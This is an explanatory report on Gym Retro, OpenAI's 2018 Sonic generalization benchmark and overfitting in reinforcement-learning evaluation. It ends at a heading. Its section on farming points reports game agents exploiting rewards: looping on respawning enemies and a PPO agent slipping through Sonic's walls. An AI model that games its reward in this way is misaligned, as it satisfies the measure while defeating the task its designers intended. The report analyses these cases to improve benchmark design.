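# Gym Retro, the 2018 Sonic contest and overfitting to training environments

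## How game-playing agents were trained and scored before 2018

Gym Retro is a software package for training artificial intelligence programs on classic console games. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it in the spring of 2018 and used it to run a two-month public contest, in which entrants built programs to play levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* that the programs had not practiced on. This condition was unusual because researchers normally trained a program on a game and then reported how well it did on the same game. Some of their colleagues thought such scores were poor evidence of what the program had learned. The argument dates back to at least 2011 and continued for years after the contest.

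### Agents, environments and rewards

The game-playing programs in this report use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The program is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation (usually the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (a combination of buttons). The environment then returns the next observation and a number, the *reward*, which in an Atari game is normally the points just gained. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting point until the game ends. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward per episode.

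Most algorithms train an agent to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts for more the sooner it comes. Researchers report scores as the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode.

Rainbow, one of two algorithms that recur in the history of the Sonic contest, descends from deep Q-learning, or DQN. DQN trains a network to estimate the value of each action, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays on from there. After every step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward received plus the best estimate for the next situation, and shifts the old estimate toward that sum. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. DQN also stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. Rainbow adds several later improvements, such as replaying the more instructive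 experiences more often. Irpan (2018) reports in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that Rainbow beat human-level scores on more than 40 of 57 Atari games. Its median score across the games reached the human level after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, while the original DQN did not reach that level in 200 million frames.

PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of values. The policy is a network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. One batch of play is a small, noisy sample, so a large adjustment can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move any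 action's probability far in a single update. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) set the limit at 0.2, or 20%, for Sonic in *Gotta Learn Fast*. At that setting, an update gains nothing more by raising an action's probability past 0.60 if it started at 0.50.

### One Atari game at a time

The standard test for game-playing agents in the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface to games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented it as a test of general ability, in which the same algorithm, without game-specific knowledge, should cope with dozens of games that other people had designed to challenge human players. The paper reported results on more than 55 games, and hundreds of papers followed.

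In a typical experiment, a researcher took a network with random weights and trained it to play one game, such as *Space Invaders*. Training commonly lasted 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. The researcher then reported the agent's average score in the same game. For each new game, the researcher trained a new network from scratch.

Laboratories measured an agent's final performance in different ways, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues surveyed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Some groups stopped training and averaged the scores from a set of evaluation episodes. The DQN team tested the network at intervals during training and reported the score of the best version, which hides any later collapse and can bias the estimate upward. Machado and colleagues preferred to average the last 100 training episodes at 10,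 50, 100 and 200 million frames, because this reveals unstable learning. All of these methods scored the agent on the same game it had trained on.

The ALE came with a split between training and test games, which was used only for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes by hand, such as how fast the network learns. Bellemare and colleagues chose these settings on five games, then ran the algorithm with them on the remaining games. This kept researchers from tailoring the settings to the test games, but each network still trained on the same game that supplied its score. Machado and colleagues found that some later work had chosen settings on the entire suite, and some had tuned them separately for each game.

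### Training scores and test scores

In supervised learning, which trains a program on labeled examples, testing on the training data like this would disqualify a result. To build a classifier of animal photographs, a researcher trains it on one set of pictures and measures its accuracy on another. A program that had only stored the training pictures and their labels would score perfectly on the first set and at chance on the second, so only the second score is evidence that the program can recognize animals.

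The same separation works for games if whole environments take the place of pictures. The agent trains on some levels, and the researcher scores it on others of the same kind. The difference between the two averages is the *generalization gap*:

> generalization gap = average score on training levels − average score on test levels

Suppose an agent averages 8,000 points on the four levels it trained on and 3,000 on two levels it has never played. Much of what it learned was useful only on the training levels. In this report, *overfitting* means doing well in the training environments using methods that fail in new ones of the same kind.

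The gap should be considered together with the test score, because a weak agent can have a small gap. An agent that averages 1,200 on its training levels and 1,100 on the new ones has a gap of only 100, even though it is the worse player on both. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports environments where the gap was small only because the agents did poorly on both training and test levels.

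The usual Atari procedure had no test levels, so nobody could compute the gap between training and test scores. An agent with a published score of 8,000 might have scored 7,900 or just 300 on a new level.

The original ALE had no randomness that could be used to separate training episodes from test episodes. In a simulator with some randomness, each new episode may differ enough from the last to serve as a small test. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds its train/test split this way, using one set of random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulator's chance events) for training and another for testing.

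### Winning by memory

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and neither did the emulator in the ALE. Each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using the screen.

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm called the Brute to make this point. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the points that followed. Because the game never varies, trying a sequence once shows exactly how many points it earns. The Brute works backward from the ends of the branches to find the best continuation at every fork. It then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action. If the new action leads to a higher score, it becomes part of the best sequence.

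The Brute barely learns in the ordinary sense, but it scored well. In an earlier comparison that Machado and colleagues cite, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own trial on five games, with 50 million frames of play each, it roughly doubled DQN's score on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. It scored far below DQN on *Beam Rider* and *Seaquest* and made almost no progress in *Freeway*, so memorizing did not work on every game. But because it worked on some, the benchmark did not distinguish learning to play from memorizing a sequence of moves.

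Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every step there is a fixed probability, which they set at 0.25, that the environment ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the action it executed just before:

> executed action = the agent's new choice, with probability 0.75; the previously executed action, with probability 0.25

A quick calculation shows why this ruins a recitation. If a sequence calls for twenty changes of button in a row, the chance that all twenty happen on time is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3 percent. An agent that watches the screen can see that its jump came late and correct for it. An agent that replays a list cannot. Machado and colleagues trained and scored the algorithms again under the new rule:

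| Game | The Brute, deterministic | The Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96 percent of its *Asterix* score and 90 percent of its *Space Invaders* score, while DQN's scores hardly changed. On these games at least, DQN was reacting to what was on the screen, which rules out the crudest form of memorization.

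Before sticky actions, the DQN team began each evaluation with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, and another group started episodes from positions that human players had reached. Both methods vary only the opening, and the rest of the game stays deterministic, so an algorithm like the Brute still does well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones does break the determinism, but a random action can kill the agent in games such as *Q\*bert*, where a single wrong hop sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge, and the bad move will probably not persist long enough to kill it. The Sonic benchmark later adopted a close variant of sticky actions.

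Sticky actions change only the timing of the agent's moves. The level's layout and the enemies' appearance stay the same on every attempt, so an agent can respond to the screen at every step and still have learned only what to do at a particular ledge against a particular background. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the usual ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent overfitting or even detect it. Agents that had all reached the best possible reward in training could perform very differently in test conditions. Machado and colleagues did not claim that sticky actions would necessarily prevent or detect overfitting. The ALE release that introduced sticky actions also added alternative game modes and difficulty settings, which later researchers used for a different kind of test.

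### Criticism before the Sonic contest

*Gotta Learn Fast: A New Benchmark for Generalization in RL*, the April 2018 paper that introduced the Sonic benchmark, said that research in the field tended to "train on the test set". *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) had made the same complaint before the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) existed and before deep networks came into the field.

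They use the term *evaluation overfitting* for when an algorithm does well in its designer's test but badly across the range of conditions the test was supposed to represent. They call that range the *target distribution*. One variety is *data overfitting*, where the trained classifier or policy fits its particular sample of data too closely. They worried more about *environment overfitting*, where the learning algorithm itself has become too specialized to the benchmark. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a widely used exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a designer could write it into the agent from the start, and the agent would beat every competitor that had to learn.

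Whiteson and colleagues were concerned about a gradual process, not deliberate cheating. A designer with a simulator can try any number of learning rates and ways of representing the screen, and each attempt adds a little more knowledge of the benchmark to the design. When scores rise over the years, it is hard to tell whether the algorithms have improved or their designers have become more familiar with the benchmark.

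The paper treats data overfitting as a minor problem in reinforcement learning because a simulator can always supply fresh data. That judgment has held up less well than the rest of the paper. In a deterministic game, an agent that repeats its actions gets an identical episode, and a large neural network trained on a few fixed levels has ample capacity to learn their details. Later criticism, including the part about Sonic, mostly concerns overfitting by the trained policy and only secondarily overfitting by the designer.

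Whiteson and colleagues proposed a solution that applies to both problems. An evaluator should define a family of environments, with a probability for each, and draw new members of the family for the test. In one reinforcement learning competition of the time, for example, the agent had to hover a helicopter without knowing the wind speed in advance, which changed from trial to trial. If designers know the family, other researchers can repeat the test years later. Alternatively, a neutral third party can keep the family secret and release only a few samples for practice, much as in a contest with hidden levels. Whiteson and colleagues judged that secrecy gives the best protection but is practical mainly for one-off events such as competitions.

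Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, opened a section on overfitting in his February 2018 post with a joke about this worry: deep reinforcement learning is popular because it is the "only area in ML where it's socially acceptable to train on the test set." He presented the line as a quotation and linked to a source, though people often credit him with it. Naik's summary of the post, written a couple of weeks later, describes the source as a tweet, but neither Irpan nor Naik names its author.

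Irpan argued that a researcher who wants a good result in one environment is "free to overfit like crazy", but that this hurts performance in any other. DQN, he pointed out, puts all its learning into getting very good at one game. He also gave two examples from outside Atari. In a study he had worked on of a two-player mathematical game, an agent trained against a perfect opponent reached high performance, then did worse against an imperfect one, which ought to have been easier to beat. In another group's laser-tag experiment, pairs of agents learned to hunt each other down, but the behavior broke down when the researchers matched players from two training runs that differed only in their random seed. Both examples involve changes of opponent rather than level layout, so they are indirect evidence about platform games, but they show that an agent with a good training score can have a very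 narrow skill. Irpan granted that training on a wide range of environments should in principle solve the problem, but he doubted that the methods of the day could cope with such a range.

### When one environment is enough

Training and testing an agent in the same environment is not wrong in itself. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish *fitting* from *overfitting*. Fitting means tailoring an algorithm to the conditions in which people will use it, at the expense of conditions in which they will not, and they consider it always desirable. For example, a program built to play Go on the standard board does not need to handle other boards. When the test is the actual task, the score matters for its own sake, and holding back part of the task for testing would only deprive the agent of useful practice. They add that if there is only one environment and its workings are known, a planning method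 that computes good actions directly may work better than learning.

Critics of the ALE sometimes overlook that its designers wanted to test learning algorithms. If one algorithm learns dozens of dissimilar games from the screen alone, using the same settings for each, that is evidence that the algorithm is general, even though each network it produces is trained for only one game. The evidence is weaker, but still counts, where researchers tuned the settings on the games they reported.

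Uber's researchers defended determinism as a convenience in late 2018, when they presented Go-Explore, an algorithm that did very well on two Atari games in which points are notoriously hard to find. Irpan (2018), in a post that November, quotes their argument that a simulator can be predictable and restorable to any saved state while the agent looks for a solution, and that the researcher can switch on randomness afterward to make the solution robust. This is sensible advice about training, but it leaves open which version of the environment should produce the final score.

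A score from the training environment does not show that an agent is skilled at that kind of game. If an algorithm trains on *Space Invaders* for 200 million frames, its average score shows how well it plays *Space Invaders*. To say that the agent has learned to dodge and shoot is to guess how it would play against a different formation of aliens, which the experiment never tested. Readers probably make this guess so easily because a person with the same score would almost certainly cope with the change. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks success in the training environment as the weakest form of generalization. To test for stronger forms, researchers needed environments similar enough for skill to carry over but different enough for memorization to fail. The Atari games were a poor source of such environments because each had its own rules and look.

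## Gym Retro: console games turned into learning environments

Games for the Sega Genesis, a home console of the late 1980s and 1990s, were a better source. Many have lots of levels that share physics and objects but differ in layout, as OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) pointed out when it announced the Sonic competition. Compared with the Atari 2600, the Genesis also has better graphics, more buttons and more than 500 times as much memory, so its games tend to be more complex.

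A console game sends a picture to a television and takes input from a controller, but it has no output that gives another program a reward or signals the end of an attempt. Gym Retro adds both without changing the game.

### From cartridge to environment

Gym Retro runs each game in an emulator, a program that imitates a console's hardware on an ordinary computer. OpenAI used existing emulators, such as Stella for the Atari 2600 and Genesis Plus GX for the Genesis. They all support libretro, a shared programming interface, so Gym Retro can use the same commands on every console to load a game, press buttons and advance to the next frame. Gym Retro presents every game through Gym, OpenAI's standard interface for reinforcement learning, so a researcher whose algorithm already works with Gym can try it on a console game with little extra code.

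Nichol and colleagues list four components for each game:

- The *ROM* is a file containing the program and data from the cartridge.
- A *save state* is a snapshot of the console at one moment, usually the start of a level. Each episode begins by restoring it, so the agent never has to get through the title screen and menus.
- The *data file* lists the places in the console's memory where the game keeps useful numbers, such as the score or the remaining lives.
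- A *scenario* uses those numbers to define the reward and the conditions that end an episode.

At each step, the agent chooses a combination of buttons, and the emulator runs the game for about 1/60 of a second with those buttons held down. Gym Retro then reads the listed memory addresses, calculates the reward and checks whether the episode is over. It returns both results, along with the new picture and the values of the listed variables.

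By default the agent sees only the screen image, according to Gym Retro's *Python API* documentation, but a researcher can give it the console's memory instead. Gym Retro returns the variables separately for the researcher's use, so in the usual setup the reward depends on exact numbers that the agent never sees.

### From Sonic's position to a reward

To reward an agent for moving right in the first Sonic game, a designer needs to know where the game stores Sonic's horizontal position. A memory map on TASVideos, a site about extremely fast playthroughs that people build with emulators, gives the address as FFD008 in hexadecimal, or 16,764,936 in decimal. The position takes up two bytes and counts pixels. An entry for it in the data file, which uses a plain-text format called JSON, could look like this:

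```json
"x": {"address": 16764936, "type": ">u2"}
```

The code `>u2` means that the number is stored with its more significant byte first (`>`), is never negative (`u`), and is two bytes long (`2`). If the two bytes are 01 and 2C in hexadecimal, Sonic's position is 1 × 256 + 44 = 300.

The scenario then turns the position into a reward:

```json
"reward": {"variables": {"x": {"reward": 1.0, "penalty": 1.0}}}
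```

Unless the designer chooses otherwise, Gym Retro uses the change in a variable since the previous step. It multiplies an increase by the `reward` number and a decrease by the `penalty` number. If Sonic runs right for two steps and then drifts back, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Bytes in memory | Position | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 2C | 300 | | |
| 1 | 01 32 | 306 | +6 | +6 |
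| 2 | 01 38 | 312 | +6 | +6 |
| 3 | 01 35 | 309 | −3 | −3 |

The total is 9, which is also the distance between Sonic's first and last positions. This holds for a run of any length, because the intermediate positions cancel out:

> (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀

The agent therefore gains nothing by running back and forth. If the designer set the penalty for moving left to 0, the agent could collect points forever by going back and forth over the same few pixels. The Sonic benchmark uses a reward based on the same distance, scaled so that long and short levels offer the same total reward.

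The scenario must also define when an episode ends. Data Crystal's *Sonic the Hedgehog (Genesis)/RAM map* lists FFFE12 as the address of the number of lives. A designer can end the episode when this number reaches zero, or when it drops by one, which makes each life a separate attempt.

These addresses apply only to the first game. *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* stores the horizontal position at FFB008, and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles* stores it at FFB010. Each new game needs its own data file, with addresses that someone has to find.

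Gym Retro's *Game Integration* guide explains how to find a value such as the score in a game's memory, and how easily this can go wrong. The designer plays the game while searching its memory for a value that changes at the right moments, then overwrites that value to see whether the game responds. If nothing happens, the designer has probably found a copy, such as the high score, which often matches the current score. Some games store each digit of the score separately, and others leave off the final zeros, so that a displayed score of 2,400 is stored as 24. If the data file gives the score too many bytes, Gym Retro may also read a neighboring value, and the agent will receive an enormous reward when the game uses that memory in a later level.

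Small mistakes in these files change what the agent learns and what score the researcher reports. The guide recommends testing a scenario over several levels in a row and choosing a simple, reliable end condition over a more accurate one that sometimes fails. If zero lives is hard to detect, for example, stopping the game with one life left is better than using a "game over" signal that also goes off between levels.

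### Universe and the Retro Learning Environment

Gym Retro was OpenAI's second attempt at a large collection of environments, after Universe, which was released in late 2016. OpenAI said it could not get good results from Universe and gave three reasons.

Universe ran asynchronously, which means the game continued while the agent chose its action. An agent on a slow computer would respond to an outdated picture, so its score depended partly on the hardware. Universe could run only in real time, and at that speed a typical Atari experiment would take more than a month in a single copy of the game. Universe also extracted the game's state from the screen, which was often unreliable. If the software misread a digit of the score, the agent would receive a false reward.

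Gym Retro avoids all three problems because it controls the emulator. The game pauses until the agent has chosen an action, then advances one step as fast as the computer allows, and Gym Retro reads the score directly from memory. However, the choice of games is narrower, because Gym Retro can only run games for consoles with a suitable emulator, and only after someone has located each game's variables in memory.

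The Arcade Learning Environment already worked this way for Atari games. Another group's Retro Learning Environment, which OpenAI named as the inspiration for Gym Retro, extended the idea to newer consoles and also used libretro. The main practical difference was that designers had to define each environment in C++ for the Retro Learning Environment, while Gym Retro used JSON files like the ones above. Anyone who could find the right addresses could therefore add a game without programming an emulator interface, which was important because OpenAI wanted a very large collection.

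Gym Retro had no built-in protection against memorization. Its games are deterministic, like those in the original Arcade Learning Environment, and its *Getting Started* guide includes an implementation of the Brute, an algorithm that memorizes sequences of button presses. Researchers had to add randomness and separate test levels themselves, as OpenAI did for Sonic.

### Two releases in 2018

OpenAI released a beta version of Gym Retro on April 5, 2018, the day the Sonic contest began. It had 30 Genesis games, all from a bundle Sega sold through the online store Steam, and 62 Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment.

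The full version followed on May 25, with more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announcement listed Sega's Genesis and Master System, and Nintendo's NES, SNES and Game Boy. The release also had preliminary support for the Sega Game Gear, the Game Boy Color, the Game Boy Advance and NEC's TurboGrafx. OpenAI warned that some games were still in beta too. It kept the new code on a separate branch until the contest was over to avoid breaking the entrants' programs.

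The same release included the integration tool that OpenAI's staff used to add games. A designer can use it to create save states, search memory and watch the reward change while playing. The tool can also record a playthrough as a movie file, which contains only the starting state and the sequence of button presses. The game is deterministic, so the emulator can recreate every frame from these. The small files are convenient for reviewing an agent's play or storing human play as training data.

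OpenAI intended the larger collection for a harder problem than the contest's, transferring skills from one game to another, and expected it to be difficult. Algorithms such as PPO did very well at games with frequent rewards and a need for fast reactions, like the space shooter *Gradius*, where each enemy is worth points and survival depends on dodging. They struggled when rewards were rare or when the agent had to plan more than a few seconds ahead, and OpenAI said many games in the collection were like this.

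### Games not included

The figure of 1,000 games refers to sets of save states, data files and scenarios. OpenAI supplied ROMs only for a few non-commercial test programs, such as the space shooter *Airstriker*, and users had to obtain the rest themselves.

Gym Retro checks that a user has the right file. For each game it stores a hash, a short code calculated from the ROM's contents. If even one byte of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. An import program calculates the hash of every ROM in the user's folder and copies only the ones that match. The check matters because publishers often released several versions of a game, and a different version may keep its variables at other addresses. The designers generally chose the American version.

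Two laboratories that pass this check are running the same game, which helps in reproducing results, but a laboratory without the ROM cannot run the experiment. Researchers could get the 30 games in the beta by buying Sega's bundle. The full release had no equivalent, and the documentation pointed users to an Internet Archive collection for many of the ROMs. A research group that could not get a game, or whose employer objected to the source, had to leave it out, and its average score would cover a different set of games from everyone else's.

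Even with a matching ROM, a published result is hard to repeat unless the paper also specifies the save state, the scenario and any randomness the researcher added, because these affect the score. Avoiding this problem was one practical advantage of a fixed benchmark on a few Sonic games over a free choice from a thousand games.

### Farming points and slipping through walls

The guide to adding games describes an ideal reward of one point for beating the game and nothing for anything else. But an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random will almost never win, so it would have no reward to learn from. Designers therefore usually reward the game's score, which is easier to earn, and hope that an agent with a high score will also make progress.

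OpenAI found numerous games where this did not happen. Its announcement of the full release showed agents playing *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, two Genesis action games, with the increase in score as the reward. Both agents got caught in endless loops that earned points quickly, and they stopped trying to finish the game. The integration guide warns that a common cause is an enemy that reappears each time the player defeats it, as happens in some games, so an agent can stand in one place and attack it for the whole episode. The guide suggests a different reward for such games, but adds that the alternatives are often very specific to one game and tricky to get right.

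Farming points is a separate problem from overfitting, although in both cases an agent gets a high score without doing what the researcher wanted. Suppose an agent finds a reappearing enemy on every training level and earns 50,000 points per episode from it. On new levels with the same enemy, it earns 49,000. The generalization gap is small and the test score is high, but the agent hasn't finished any levels. The reward was a bad measure of progress, and testing on new levels doesn't reveal this. To notice it, a researcher has to watch the agent or count something else, such as completed levels.

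An agent can overfit even when its reward is sensible. It might finish every training level, as its designer hoped, and then fall into the first unfamiliar pit on a new one. Test levels do reveal this problem. More training levels may help an agent that has overfitted, but they will only give a point-farming agent more practice at farming points.

OpenAI's third example is harder to classify. An agent it trained with PPO on Sonic learned to slip through the walls of a level, which let it move farther right and score higher. The reward was for moving right, toward the end of the level, and the agent did so. OpenAI presented this as another odd behavior caused by the reward function, but the fault was at least partly in the game, whose walls were not completely solid.

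Speedrunners have known about such faults in Sonic for years. According to TASVideos, when Sonic gets partly stuck in the ground or a wall while the player holds left or right, the game may push him out in the opposite direction at 16 to 32 pixels per frame. A player can therefore hold left to send Sonic right, through the scenery. OpenAI did not say whether its agent had used this bug.

Whether slipping through a wall is a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. It is a good discovery for someone who wants the fastest possible run, but it spoils the measurement for a researcher who wants to know if an agent can find its way around obstacles. It is also overfitting if the trick works only at one particular wall and the agent has learned nothing else, because its score will drop sharply on a level without that wall. A trick that works everywhere will help the agent score well on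 new levels too.

### Maintenance, archiving and a successor

OpenAI did not keep developing Gym Retro for long. The last version on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, is 0.8.0, from 2020. PyPI offers it only for Python 3.6 to 3.8, and official support for Python 3.8 ended in 2024. OpenAI labeled the project as in maintenance and said to expect only bug fixes and minor updates. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed 61 unresolved issues and no change to the code since February 2024. OpenAI archived the repository on May 29, 2026, so people can still read and copy the code but can't add to it there.

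Development continues in stable-retro, a modified copy of Gym Retro started by Mathieu Poliquin and now hosted by the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement learning software. The foundation's *stable-retro* page lists support for Python 3.7 to 3.12, more consoles, including the Sega Saturn, and games in which two agents can play against each other. Stable-retro uses Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, so programs from 2018 may need changes. Save states, data files and scenarios work as before, and users still have to find their own ROMs.

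Researchers have also used the collection as a source of training data, which does not require an agent that plays well. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) wanted data for a *world model*, a network that predicts a game's next images from earlier images and the player's actions. They used stable-retro to build RetroAct, a set of 974 games labelled by how the player moves, the camera's viewpoint and the direction of movement. Platform games were the largest group, with 483 titles. To train the first version of the model, they had an agent press random buttons in 200 of these games and recorded about 4.6 million images.

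Savov and colleagues ignored the games' built-in rewards when they collected this data, so a scenario that encouraged point farming could not affect it. But random play rarely gets far into a level, so they trained a second agent to seek out situations where the world model's predictions were most uncertain, and used the data it collected to improve the model. They collected the test data with agents trained on each game's built-in rewards.

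## The Sonic benchmark: rules, scoring and first results

OpenAI's Sonic benchmark fixes the starting points, reward, end conditions and randomness for three Sonic games, so every laboratory runs the same test. Nichol and colleagues published the rules in April 2018, with scores for five algorithms and four human players. They wanted to find out whether practice on some levels helps an agent learn other levels faster.

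### Familiar scenery, new layouts

The benchmark uses *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which have nearly the same rules and controls. The player guides Sonic, a very fast hedgehog, from the left end of a level to the right, past enemies, spikes and pits. Some parts of the levels require more than running and jumping. In one zone, Sonic has to jump on a lever that throws a weight into the air, then wait for the weight to land back on the lever and launch him over an obstacle. In another, he has to leap from a swing at exactly the right time to reach a high platform.

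Each game consists of zones, and most zones have two or three acts, which usually share scenery and objects but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues treat every act as a separate level. They left out acts that were only boss fights and acts that did not suit the reward, which requires a finish line somewhere to the right. The third act of Scrap Brain Zone has no such line, according to a copy of the reward script in Angry_Panda's *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, a Chinese blog post about the contest's technical rules.

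That left 58 levels. To pick the test levels, Nichol and colleagues randomly drew zones with more than one act, then drew one act from each zone selected. This gave 11 test levels and 47 training levels. Green Hill Act 2, for example, is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. An agent trained on the whole training set will therefore have seen most of the scenery and objects in the test, but none of the layouts.

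An agent that has only memorized when to jump in the training acts should do badly under this split. But an agent that recognizes an enemy only by its exact colors can still do well, because the enemy looks the same in the test act. The split is a fairly mild test, and OpenAI called it the "easier problem" compared with transfer between games.

### Timesteps, delays and episodes

At each timestep, the agent receives the full color picture, 320 by 224 pixels, and chooses a combination of the controller's 12 buttons. Only eight combinations are essential in Sonic, such as right, left, jump, or right and down together, and the neural-network baselines choose from seven of them. A timestep lasts four frames, or about 1/15 of a second.

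To stop agents from simply reciting a sequence of buttons, the benchmark uses *sticky frame skip*, a variant of the sticky actions in the Arcade Learning Environment. With probability 0.25, each new action starts one frame late, and the previous action fills the gap. If the agent switches from running right (R) to jumping (J), the game receives one of these two sequences:

```text
On time:         R R R R   J J J J
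One frame late:  R R R R   R J J J
```

In the Atari version, a delay can last for several frames because there is a new random chance of delay at every step. In Sonic, it never lasts longer than 1/60 of a second. A recorded sequence will almost never play back exactly, but each button press comes at nearly the right time, so replaying it can still work fairly well where the timing doesn't have to be exact.

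An episode ends when Sonic crosses the finish line, loses a life or has played for 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes. The agent can't restart early to abandon a bad attempt. On levels that end with a boss fight, Nichol and colleagues put the finish line before the boss because they wanted to test exploration, navigation and speed.

### Points for distance

The score for an episode depends on how far right Sonic is when it ends:

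> score = 9,000 × (distance from start ÷ distance from start to finish) + time bonus
>
> time bonus = 1,000 × (1 − t ÷ 4,500) if Sonic finishes at timestep t, otherwise 0

| Attempt | Distance | Time bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic dies 60% of the way along | 5,400 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Sonic reaches 60%, turns back and dies at 50% | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Sonic finishes at timestep 3,000 | 9,000 | 333 | 9,333 |
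| Sonic finishes at timestep 1,500 | 9,000 | 667 | 9,667 |

The levels differ greatly in length. In the script that Angry_Panda reproduces, the finish line is at horizontal position 9,568 in Green Hill Act 1 and at 4,432 in Labyrinth Act 2. Sonic starts near the left edge, so he earns a little under one point per pixel of progress in Green Hill and a little over two in Labyrinth.

Speed has little effect on the score. An agent that finishes at timestep 1,500 instead of 3,000 gains only 333 points, as much as a failing agent would gain by getting 4 percent further. Nichol and colleagues doubted that their agents could make use of the bonus, because of discounting. Their PPO agent used γ = 0.99, so a reward 1,500 timesteps away counts for 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰ of its value, less than a millionth.

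A reward for moving right helps a new agent, because almost any progress earns points at once. But the quickest way to more points isn't always the way to the finish. Nichol and colleagues give the example of Labyrinth Act 2, where Sonic runs right for a while, then has to go back left and take another route. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to where the detour began to cost points. Suppose that the obstacle is 20 percent of the way along the level and the other route begins at 14 percent:

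| Part of the route | Position afterward | Official reward | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as far as the obstacle | 20% | +1,800 | +1,800 |
| Left, to the other route | 14% | −540 | 0 |
| Right again, level with the obstacle | 20% | +540 | 0 |
| Further right | 25% | +450 | +450 |

An agent that stands at the obstacle until time runs out scores 1,800, while one that tries the detour and dies at the far end scores 1,260. Half-finished attempts at the correct route therefore score lower than giving up, so an agent can't discover the route by following increases in its score.

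The neural-network baselines trained on the modified reward in the last column, which is positive only when Sonic gets further right than he has been before in that episode. The published scores still use the official reward. The change removes the penalty for going back, but the agent still has no signal for when to turn around and must play 300 to 450 timesteps without reward. At γ = 0.99, the points beyond the detour count for at most 5 percent of their value when the agent has to decide whether to turn around.

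### Learning during the test

An agent may use the training levels without limit. It then plays each test level for 1 million timesteps, or about 18.5 hours of game time, and may keep learning throughout. The contest had the same rule, which Angry_Panda quotes as allowing an agent to "adjust its weights" during the test. A separate copy of the agent plays each test level, so nothing it learns on one can help it on another.

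For each level, the evaluator averages the scores of all episodes in the million timesteps, including the early ones, when the agent plays poorly. The final score is the average over the 11 levels.

Early failures weigh heavily in this calculation because a short episode counts as much as a long one. Suppose that an agent spends the first half of its time dying after 500 timesteps with 1,000 points, then suddenly masters the level and finishes every time at timestep 2,000 with 9,556 points. It has played 1,000 bad episodes and 250 good ones:

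> (1,000 × 1,000 + 250 × 9,556) ÷ 1,250 ≈ 2,711

To score well on the benchmark, an agent has to learn quickly. An agent that finishes the level for more than nine hours of game time can still have a lower average than one that never gets more than a third of the way through but does so from the start of training.

Nichol and colleagues let agents practise for a million timesteps during the test, because the algorithms of the time could make some progress in that period. This equals 4 million frames, a fiftieth of the usual allowance for an Atari game. They wanted the test to be easier than a zero-shot test, which would score a network frozen before the first test episode. They also wanted it to be harder than unlimited practice, which would leave an agent with little need to use earlier experience.

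The agent therefore still trains on the level it is scored on, as in the older benchmarks, but only for a limited time. Its score reflects both what it learned on the training levels and what it learned during the test, possibly in part by memorizing the layout. Running the same algorithm from random weights and comparing the scores partly separates these two effects.

### Humans, PPO and Rainbow

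Four people provided the human baseline. Each practiced on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour. Their average score was 7,438. OpenAI noted that the algorithms played each test level for much longer, about eighteen hours. The humans had less time to improve, but they had a lifetime of experience with falling objects, obstacles and, quite possibly, other games.

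PPO, starting from random weights on each test level, averaged 1,489. It collects a batch of 8,192 timesteps, makes four passes over it to update the network, then discards the batch. In a million timesteps it collects only about 122 batches.

Rainbow did much better from random weights, averaging 2,749. Unlike PPO, it keeps its last 500,000 timesteps for reuse, which is probably one reason it learned more from limited training.

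### JERK, a baseline that ignores the screen

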